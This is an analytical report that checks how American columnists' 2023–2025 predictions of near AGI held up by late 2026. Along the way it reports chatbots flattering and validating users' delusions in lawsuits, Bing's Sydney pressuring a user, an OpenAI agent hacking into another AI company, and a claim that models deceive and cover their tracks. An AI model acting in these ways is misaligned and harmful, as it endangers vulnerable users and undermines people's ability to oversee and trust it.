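# How columnists' 2023–2025 predictions of near AGI held up

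## What did the columnists predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Between 2023 and 2025, several prominent American columnists, most of them at The New York Times, wrote that AGI or something like it was probably only years away and that society was not ready for it. Sceptics answered them, in one case within a day.

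The columns are about language models, which are programs that companies train on huge quantities of text to predict the next word, and that can then answer questions, write essays or produce computer code. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. In 2024 developers began to sell reasoning models, which are language models trained, partly by rewarding correct results, to work through intermediate steps before answering. On AIME 2024, a set of very hard competition math problems, OpenAI's standard model GPT-4o scored 9% and its reasoning model o1 scored 74%, according to a column by Kevin Roose of the Times, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*.

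An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's Deep Research, an early example, searches the web and writes an analytical brief in minutes.

### The columns

Ezra Klein, a Times opinion columnist, wrote the earliest of the pieces, *This Changes Everything*, on 12 March 2023. Klein (2023) warned that AI was moving faster than society could adapt, but he put no date on AGI.

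Two years later, on 4 March 2025, Klein released *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House. Klein opened by saying that people from AI laboratories and from government kept telling him they now expected AGI within two to three years, during Donald Trump's second term. They had once thought it might take five, ten or fifteen. Klein thought they were right about the new timeline. He also thought the country was unprepared, in part because nobody could tell him what preparing would involve.

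Later that month, Roose (2025), who covers technology, published the bluntest of the columns, *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*. He set out his position in a series of sentences beginning "I believe". His central prediction was that an AI company would claim to have built AGI very soon, probably in 2026 or 2027.

Thomas Friedman, the paper's foreign affairs columnist, endorsed Kamala Harris in late October 2024 in *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.* (Friedman, 2024), partly because he thought AGI was "likely to emerge in the next four years" and the next president would have to assemble a global coalition to govern it.

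The economist Tyler Cowen went further than any of them. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3 on 16 April 2025, and Cowen declared that it was AGI, "seriously", in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. But he expected much less upheaval to follow than the Times writers did. He argued that AGI was not much of a social event in itself and that people would need a long time to learn to use it properly, and he did not expect securities prices to move significantly.

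### One term, several meanings

These writers did not all define AGI the same way, which affects what would count as a correct prediction. Roose used what he called the usual definition, a general-purpose system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks. Buchanan gave Klein nearly the same definition, though he disliked the term. His prediction was slightly weaker than that, because he was not sure a system would quite meet the definition in the next four years or so, but he expected "something like that". Klein defined AGI as a system that can do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, and do it better than most people.

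Friedman's standard was much higher, and a system might easily pass Roose's test and still fall well short of it. He wrote about "polymathic" AGI, a system that would master physics, medicine, Shakespeare and many other fields better than any human could, and find patterns across all of them.

Cowen offered no test for AGI. He compared it to pornography and said he would know it when he saw it. In a follow-up post, which New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes, he told readers he did not mind if they preferred not to call o3 AGI, since it beat humans on a vast array of topics anyway. That is a reasonable way to treat a word, but it leaves outsiders little to check. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, said he really did not know whether o3 was AGI "given the definitional problems" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Cowen's remark about securities prices is much easier to test.

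### Whose forecast is it?

Columnists who write about AI spend much of their columns reporting what other people expect. This report therefore distinguishes a columnist's own forecasts from reported forecasts, which come from someone else and which the columnist may endorse, doubt or leave without comment. For example, Roose quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as putting AGI three to five years away. It would be unfair to count that date against Roose, who acknowledged that readers might want to discount what AI executives say because the executives profit from the excitement.

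Ross Douthat, another Times columnist, is the clearest example of a writer who reported a forecast without adopting it. In May 2025, he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote a forecast in which AI transforms or destroys human society within a few years (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Douthat introduced the scenario at length, but told his audience in the Times' recording that he was "personally skeptical" of a danger so immediate and dire.

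Klein's forecast is harder to classify as reported or his own. The New York Times described *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* with a prediction that AGI would arrive in a couple of years, followed by "That's what people tell me." From that description alone, the date seems to be only reported. But in the episode itself, Klein followed the insiders' estimate with "And I think they're right", which makes it his forecast too.

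People at firms that write a lot of software had told Klein they expected machines to write most code by the end of 2025 or 2026. He did not vouch for the date, but he added in the same exchange that he could not see how this would fail to affect the labour market. He gave no date for that effect.

Forecasts also change as one writer borrows from another. In late March 2025, Friedman returned to the subject in a column from Beijing, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Create a global architecture of trust, governance over AI* (2025). He credited Roose with observing that "full-on AGI" was coming, probably in 2026 or 2027. But Roose had given those years for when a company would claim to have built AGI, which a company could do much more easily than actually building it.

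Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied to Klein the day after the episode came out. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero". He also quoted Klein as claiming that the most transformative technology in history "is landing in a two- to three-year time frame". In the full passage, which the LessWrong thread *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* reproduces, Klein is describing how policy conversations about AI tend to begin. But Klein had endorsed the same time frame at the start of the episode, so Marcus was still right about what Klein believed.

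### Dates

Friedman's election column also predicts, without giving a date, that every doctor, nurse, architect, soldier and teacher will have a personal AI agent. He may turn out to be right, but a forecast that says "in the next four years" is more useful because it risks missing a deadline.

Klein expected AGI within two to three years and Marcus did not, so an early arrival would prove Klein right at once, while Marcus could be proved right only after the forecast period had passed. Marcus accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI as reasonable, so he and Klein were disagreeing about nearly the same event.

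The table lists the main forecasts in order of publication, with the time each writer allowed.

| Writer | Published | Forecast | Own or reported | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | 12 March 2023 | Coming AI systems will make current ones look like toys | Own | None |
| Friedman | Late October 2024 | AGI is likely to emerge | Own | Four years |
| Friedman | Late October 2024 | Polymathic AGI is "quite conceivable" | Reported, from the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie | Three to five years |
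| Klein | 4 March 2025 | AGI arrives | Reported and endorsed | Two to three years |
| Klein | 4 March 2025 | Machines write most code | Reported, from people at software-heavy firms | End of 2025 or of 2026 |
| Marcus | 5 March 2025 | AGI almost certainly does not arrive | Own | Two to three years |
| Roose | March 2025 | A company claims to have built AGI | Own | Probably 2026 or 2027, possibly 2025 |
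| Friedman, in the Oman Observer | 26 March 2025 | A superintelligent machine exists | Reported, from Mundie | Probably before Trump's presidency ends |
| Cowen, on Marginal Revolution | 16 April 2025 | Securities prices do not move significantly | Own | None |
| Douthat | 15 May 2025 | AI transforms or destroys human society | Reported, with doubts | A few years |

### Three sentences from one column

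Roose's column shows how much the wording of a prediction matters, because his "I believe" sentences look alike but need to be assessed quite differently.

Roose believed that "one or more AI companies will claim they've created an artificial general intelligence", probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone can check this by looking for such an announcement by the end of 2027. But Roose did not restrict the forecast to the leading companies, so on a literal reading, a claim from an obscure start-up would fulfil it. He also predicted that people would argue over whether the announced system was "real" AGI, and added that the argument mostly would not matter. The forecast could therefore come true without settling whether the system was AGI, which is the question most readers care about.

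Later in the column he implied a second forecast. He wrote that we should prepare "even if AGI arrives a decade later than I expect", in 2036 rather than 2026. So he expected AGI itself in about 2026, as well as the claim that it had been achieved, and the two forecasts need to be judged separately.

He also believed that powerful AI would produce trillions of dollars in "economic value" over the next decade and shift political and military power toward the countries that control it. The decade ends in March 2035, so a slow year or a stock-market crash before then would not prove him wrong, though very large gains could prove him right early. "Economic value" is ambiguous. It could mean AI companies' revenue, extra national output, or the price of AI shares, and investors can add trillions to share prices before the technology has produced anything like that amount. The prediction about power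 is even vaguer, since there is no agreed measure of how far power has shifted.

The last of the three sentences is "the right time to start preparing for AGI is now." By Roose's own account, this is good advice even if AGI does not come until 2036, because most of the preparations he had heard proposed (a modern energy grid, stronger cybersecurity, AI literacy in schools) were things governments ought to be doing anyway. No event could show the sentence to be false, but one can still argue with it. Marcus thought that the assumption of imminent AGI was steering money and policy toward the wrong technology. That is a serious objection to at least some kinds of preparation, but it is about priorities, so the date AGI arrives will not settle it.

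Roose made a similar but separate claim that no level of government had a realistic plan for the risks or the benefits. This claim is about the world in March 2025, and evidence can count for or against it.

### The five verdicts

Evidence up to early December 2026 counts, and each forecast falls under one of five verdicts:

- *Borne out*: the event happened as the writer worded it, within the time the writer gave.
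- *Partly borne out*: some of what the writer forecast happened, or it happened late or in a weaker form.
- *Not borne out*: the time ran out without the event, or something happened that the writer had ruled out.
- *Not yet due*: the time has not run out, and nothing has settled the matter early.
- *Not checkable*: the wording leaves no observable result that could decide the matter.

An undated forecast can receive either of the first two verdicts if the events it predicted have happened. Otherwise it counts as not checkable, because the writer gave no deadline.

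Hedged predictions are harder to judge. Roose wrote "probably" and conceded that he and many others could be wrong about their timelines. One miss does not refute a "probably", just as one dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about 70% of hundreds of such days. A columnist makes only a handful of such predictions, often about the same event, so nobody can run that check. The workable rule is to read "probably" as "more likely than not", judge the event as the writer described it, and consider the hedge when deciding how much a miss should count against the writer. The same rule applies to Marcus, whose "almost zero" left him very little room for error.

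## What became of the 2023 warnings?

The columnists of 2023 wrote within months of ChatGPT's release and gave almost no dates. Most of their claims were warnings about where the technology might lead. Such a warning can be judged only if the writer described an outcome readers could recognise, and Kevin Roose did this better than the others.

### A chatbot called Sydney

In February 2023, Roose spent two hours chatting with the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. The chatbot said its name was Sydney, declared its love for him and tried to convince him to leave his wife. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such systems. He now worried that the technology would learn to influence its users, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful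 ways", and might eventually become capable of "its own dangerous acts".

This is a worry more than a forecast, and he hedged the last part with "perhaps". He still described things one can look for: chatbots that are good at changing people's minds, users who do harm under the chatbots' influence, and AI systems that do something dangerous themselves.

Sydney insisted that Roose and his wife did not love each other, but it failed to persuade him, and he replied that they had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. He had also steered the conversation in a strange direction by asking about the chatbot's "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. The column therefore offered weak evidence for its own warning, and the case for that warning depends on later events.

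### How persuasive did chatbots become?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments that compared AI systems with human persuaders. Most of the team work at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them which partner they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers measured every persuader's effect against that group.

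The researchers tried to give the humans a chance of winning. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

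| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

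The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted very closely how much people changed their views, and did so better than the number of *accurate* claims.

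The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted participants again and found that the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

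Roose was therefore right that chatbots would learn to influence people, at least in text conversations with strangers who have agreed to take part. The experiments are much weaker evidence about harm. A small gift to a children's charity is far from a destructive act, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, whereas Roose feared a system that would persuade people unprompted.

### Did users come to harm?

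The evidence here comes mainly from court filings. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits whose plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence. Eight US states sued the company on similar grounds that month but had not yet proved their allegations in court.

One case matches Roose's warning closely. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. According to CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role*, his mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg had posted hours of video of his conversations, which provide some evidence independent of the estate's account. In them, the chatbot told him he was not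 mentally ill and affirmed his suspicion that people were conspiring against him. But the public chats do not show him discussing killing his mother or himself, and the estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history.

In other cases the user was the victim. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man, died by suicide in November 2025. His mother alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death to him after he told it about his mental health struggles, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, make a similar allegation. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It has argued that he misused the product and tried to get around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

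Some of the lawsuits do not bear on Roose's claim. A North Carolina man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife draw up a plan to poison him. Prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Even if the allegation is true, it would show only that the chatbot assisted her, not that it persuaded her.

In the cases that do fit, the plaintiffs mostly describe a chatbot that agreed with people who were already in trouble, which Roose's column did not anticipate. Sydney contradicted him, and he ignored it. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt, alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ. He was using GPT-4o, and Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) notes that OpenAI had to withdraw an April 2025 update to that model because it was too agreeable and flattering. Lines describes weeks of conversation that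 confirmed what he already believed, whereas the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues studied changed people's minds in a quarter of an hour by giving them many facts.

In 2023 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length of his conversation might have contributed to Sydney's odd replies, and that the company might limit how long chats could run. Two years later OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety measures could "degrade" in long conversations.

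OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* applied the first figure to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed, which gives about 560,000 people a week.

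That estimate cannot show how many people ChatGPT made worse, because many people have psychotic episodes or think about suicide for reasons unrelated to chatbots. OpenAI also warned that its detection methods produce false positives and that the estimates could change substantially.

OpenAI's figures on how its models responded are more relevant. It compared two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 mental health conversations that it had selected for difficulty. The August 2025 version responded as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the version it had released by October did so in 92%. OpenAI was grading its own product, and these conversations do not represent ordinary use, but by its own standard, the model people were using that summer handled most of them badly.

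The allegations continued after the update. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, say his conversations with ChatGPT took a troubling turn that January, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). One case is not enough to tell whether harm had become rarer.

Roose's claim about harmful acts has partly held up. Chatbots did encourage dangerous beliefs in people who went on to do terrible things, as the Soelberg videos document. The courts have to decide whether the encouragement caused the acts. Roose's word "sometimes" also made the claim easy to satisfy, because when hundreds of millions of people use a product every week, even an extremely rare outcome will happen to somebody.

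### Dangerous acts, and ordinary mistakes

In 2023 Roose told readers not to head for the nearest bunker, because Bing's chatbot could only talk about hacking computers. That reassurance no longer held in July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that one of its AI agents had hacked into another AI company. OpenAI has since said that it found nothing comparable in a review of what it calls "misaligned models", according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. But Roose had written only that AI might become *capable* of such acts, so a single case is enough to bear out this part of his warning.

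His ranking of the dangers has held up less well. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that it produced a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days, and she died in February. Her neurologist said that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have amounted to malpractice. But City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the parents also allege ChatGPT at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. If they are right, bad information and undue influence both harmed her.

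The persuasion experiments suggest that this combination could be common. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was only weakly related to the share of false claims in the conversation, with a correlation of 0.05. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The claim about the "biggest" danger can't be checked without an agreed way to measure the dangers. But Roose was probably wrong to treat error and influence as alternatives, because a persuasive system that makes mistakes is worse than either problem alone.

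### Klein's improvement curve

Klein published *This Changes Everything* two days before OpenAI released GPT-4. His only clear forecast was that coming systems would make existing ones "look like toys".

Thomas Friedman's column "Our New Promethean Moment", which the Irish Times reprinted as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once* (2023), shows what seemed astonishing that month. It describes a demonstration of GPT-4 by Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive, after which Friedman could barely sleep that night. The model summarised a museum's mission in 400 words and then in 200, did the same in Arabic and Mandarin, and then wrote a sonnet and a poem whose lines began with successive letters of the alphabet.

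By 2026, AI systems were being compared with more skilled people than a competent writer of museum brochures. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review of earlier research, which found AI systems no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 automated debating system that could not match professional debaters. The models they tested between October 2025 and May 2026 beat world champions. In mathematics, the leap on the AIME problems that Roose cited in 2025 took place between two OpenAI models from the same year. Sydney had only talked about hacking, whereas the intrusion of July 2026 was real.

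Klein correctly forecast that the systems of early 2023 would soon look primitive. He did not forecast a rate of progress, which these comparisons cannot establish because none of them measures both the original GPT-4 and a late-2026 model on one unchanged test.

He also wrote that the improvement curve was the hardest thing about AI to appreciate. This can't be checked, because it is a claim about people's intuitions and he gave no way of ranking one difficulty against another. At least one example supports it, though. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had thought about machine intelligence for decades when he argued in 2018 that translation software was nowhere near the subtlety of a human translator. By July 2023 he was telling David Brooks of the Times that ChatGPT was doing things he would never have imagined it could (Brooks 2023, *‘Human Beings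 Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*).

The best-known passage in Klein's column is harder to assess. He allowed that developers might hit an unexpected wall, and then asked "what if they don't?" By late 2026 no wall had stopped them, although many people thought in mid-2025 that one had. Klein's question can't be checked as a forecast because he had allowed for either result, but it was sound as advice to consider that developers might not hit a wall.

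Klein concluded that society must either adapt faster or make "a collective, enforceable decision" to slow the technology down, and he added that even both might not be enough. This is a recommendation, not a forecast. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are not the kind of decision he described, because the companies chose them and could end them. The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to bar the company from developing AI that can improve itself unless it can ensure that such models share human values. Such an order would be closer to what Klein described because it would be enforceable, but it would bind only one company.

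The same column passes on a forecast from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2022 that AI would probably take years, and possibly only months, to go from having a "large impact on the world" to leaving the world "unrecognizably transformed". Nobody can test that timeline without first agreeing on when the impact became large. Klein is also vague about timing in his own podcast commentary from that week, The New York Times' *My View on A.I*. He describes a "potentially brief interregnum" before change becomes too fast to be safe, but does not say how brief.

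### What vagueness bought them

Friedman's column is the vaguest of the group. He predicted that a "tornado" was about to hit and that people would have to change everything, including how they learn, compete, govern and fight wars. This prediction can't be checked, because almost any change in any of those activities would count in its favour, and a year without change would only mean that the tornado was still coming. Friedman also reported Mundie's prediction that language models would take us "toward" a form of AGI, which can't be checked either, because any improvement is a step toward it.

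These writers were too vague to be proved wrong, but also too vague to get credit for being right. Klein asked in 2023 whether AI would fill the world with artificial companions that become "our friends and our enemies" and perhaps our lovers. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users. If Klein had predicted that millions of people would form such attachments within a few years, he would have been close. But he only asked a question, in what he called a laundry list of the obvious, so it can't be scored as a forecast.

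Brooks's column shows that sceptics' predictions can also be too vague to check. He called himself an AI "limitationist", meaning he thought AI would be a marvellous tool but no match for human intelligence. He argued that it would therefore not replace us or cause the "massive social disruption" that others were warning about. He did not say how much disruption would count as massive, or by when it would have to appear. Without a deadline, no number of calm years could prove him right, though a large enough upheaval would prove him wrong.

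Brooks thought that AI did many things much faster than people but lacked the depth of a human mind. The persuasion experiments partly support this view, since the AI's lead depended on writing more and writing faster. But when the researchers removed that advantage, the AI still matched coached champions. Although persuasion is only one skill, this result is some evidence against his claim that AI was no match for human intelligence.

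After talking to Hofstadter in 2023, Brooks wrote that he still believed the limitationist view, but "a lot less fervently than I did last week". A year later his doubts had receded, and Brooks (2024) wrote in *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t* that he did not think AI would ever be able to replace humans.

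## Did AGI arrive on the columnists' schedule?

By early December 2026 none of the columnists' deadlines for AGI had passed. Kevin Roose predicted that AI companies would claim to have built it by the end of 2027. Ezra Klein endorsed two deadlines. The first, two to three years from his episode of 4 March 2025, falls between March 2027 and March 2028. The second is the end of Donald Trump's second term on 20 January 2029, so a system that arrived in late 2028 would meet only the second. The first is the fairer test, because Klein was reporting that insiders had cut their estimates from as much as fifteen years to two or three.

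| Forecast | Made | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Roose: AGI itself arrives (implied) | March 2025 | About 2026 |
| Roose: a company claims to have built AGI | March 2025 | End of 2027 |
| Klein: AGI arrives in two to three years | 4 March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Marcus: AGI almost certainly does not arrive in that time | 5 March 2025 | March 2028 |
| Friedman: AGI is likely to emerge | Late October 2024 | Late October 2028 |
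| Klein: AGI arrives during Trump's second term | 4 March 2025 | 20 January 2029 |
| Mundie, through Friedman: a superintelligent machine exists | 26 March 2025 | Probably by 20 January 2029 |
| Mundie, through Friedman: polymathic AGI is "quite conceivable" | Late October 2024 | October 2027 to October 2029 |

A forecast can still come true early, and in September 2026 the president of OpenAI said he thought AGI was already here.

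### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software much as a person does, moving between web pages, spreadsheets and desktop programs. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He expected people to look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him more fully, including the remark "For me personally, I do think we're there."

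Roose predicted that "one or more AI companies will claim they've created" an AGI. It is unclear whether OpenAI itself made that claim. Brockman was talking about something OpenAI had created, but he spoke for himself and left users to make up their own minds. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question and said that AGI was not a clearly defined, mathematically measurable threshold, according to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the launch materials made no formal claim either.

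Roose's forecast has therefore partly come true, and companies have more than a year left to make it fully true. The verdict is only partial because reporters gave Brockman the chance to say that OpenAI was claiming AGI, and he did not take it. There is a reasonable case for a better verdict, since he was speaking as OpenAI's president at an official launch and his words could count as the company's.

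His chief executive, Sam Altman, had been even less committal. Days before the launch, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, but also said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes his earlier shift from writing in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI to saying that August that the term was not useful. In another podcast interview, quoted by Windows Central, he proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said. Taken literally, this is a plainer claim than Brockman's, but Altman seems to be conceding the point to end an argument.

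### Did the definitions matter?

As Roose had predicted, people immediately began arguing about whether the new system was "real" AGI. A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) criticized Brockman for not naming a definition, test or standard of evidence, and added that there is no generally accepted test. OpenAI's charter, as Business Standard notes, defines AGI as systems that work largely on their own and do most paid work better than people. Roose's definition was instead about cognitive tasks, and a system could meet either definition before the other.

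He thought these arguments "mostly won't matter", because powerful AI would be here whatever people called it. So far he has been right about the practical side. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts no longer contain a clause that AGI would trigger. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published an essay proposing that AI developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that the company wants to base those thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Nobody would have to decide whether a model was AGI to apply such a rule.

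Klein and Marcus disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and no one can say which of them was right without deciding what counts as AGI.

### Two scores for one model

Much of the argument over Astra concerned a test called ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, puts an AI agent into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules by trying things, work out the goal, and reach it. People can solve all the games.

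According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model must choose what to save in its notes. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when a game runs long.

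Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best result in the standard one. OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In August, Nvidia reported that a system of its own had cleared every level of the public games, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026).

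The right score depends on the purpose. For comparing models, it is Astra's 62.7%, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. The Next Web published one of them and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The higher score seems a fair measure of what an AI *system* can do. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so it is odd to deny a machine that memory. ARC Prize answers that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness anyway.

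Astra was also efficient. In the second harness, it needed fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median successful player among the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games, but that solving them does not prove a system is AGI.

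Business Standard reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. This is a more direct reason to doubt that Astra can do "almost all cognitive tasks", although people might fail many of those workflows too.

### Other claims, earlier and later

Three days after the Astra launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was crediting OpenAI's model, not claiming that Nvidia had created AGI. He still had an interest in the matter, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia hardware, which he pointed out himself (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived'*).

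By November people were making larger claims. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived but did not say which model he meant. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

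LeCun's driving example is a stronger objection to ARC Prize's definition of AGI than to Klein's. Klein asked only for a system that could do what people do behind a computer, so a machine that cannot drive might still qualify. But ARC Prize's definition is about how quickly a system learns new skills, and people can learn to drive in only 20 hours.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on the same day as Musk that superintelligence "is arriving", according to News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI treated superintelligence as something nobody had built yet. The next day, Altman said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). No company formally claimed to have built AGI in these statements, so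 they do not improve the verdict on Roose's prediction.

Other writers thought AGI had arrived long before Astra. Tyler Cowen declared o3 to be AGI in April 2025, six weeks after Klein's episode. The writer Robin Sloan announced that AGI was here in a January 2026 essay that Willison (2026) quotes. Sloan argued that language models are "general" because they can attempt almost anything people put into words, whereas developers built earlier AI systems for particular purposes, such as playing Go.

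On Sloan's test, mistakes hardly count, because a system can be general and still do many things badly. Roose's 2025 definition required a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks, which is much harder than attempting them. Cowen's reason was closer to Roose's definition. He thought o3 beat humans on a vast array of topics, but he never said how many topics would be enough. If Sloan or Cowen is right, Klein's insiders were too cautious about when AGI would arrive.

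### Roose's two definitions

Shortly before his book on the AGI race came out on 6 October 2026, Roose said in an interview in CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that AI had now met "my definition of AGI". He defined AGI as a system "at least as intelligent, honest and reliable as a random stranger".

His March 2025 definition covered almost all human cognitive tasks. The new version is easier to meet in one way, because a random stranger is probably not good at mathematics or programming, but harder in others. For example, the old definition did not mention honesty, so a system could meet it while lying constantly.

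Roose's own account also weakens his claim about honesty. In the same interview he said that models were getting quite good at deception and at covering their tracks, and he called them "very intelligent, charming sociopaths", a description that does not fit most strangers. He might mean that models are honest enough in everyday use and deceive people only in unusual situations, but he did not say so or cite any comparison of models with strangers.

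He contrasted his view with that of people who think only a flawless system counts as AGI. This contrast omits his own earlier definition, which required breadth but not perfection.

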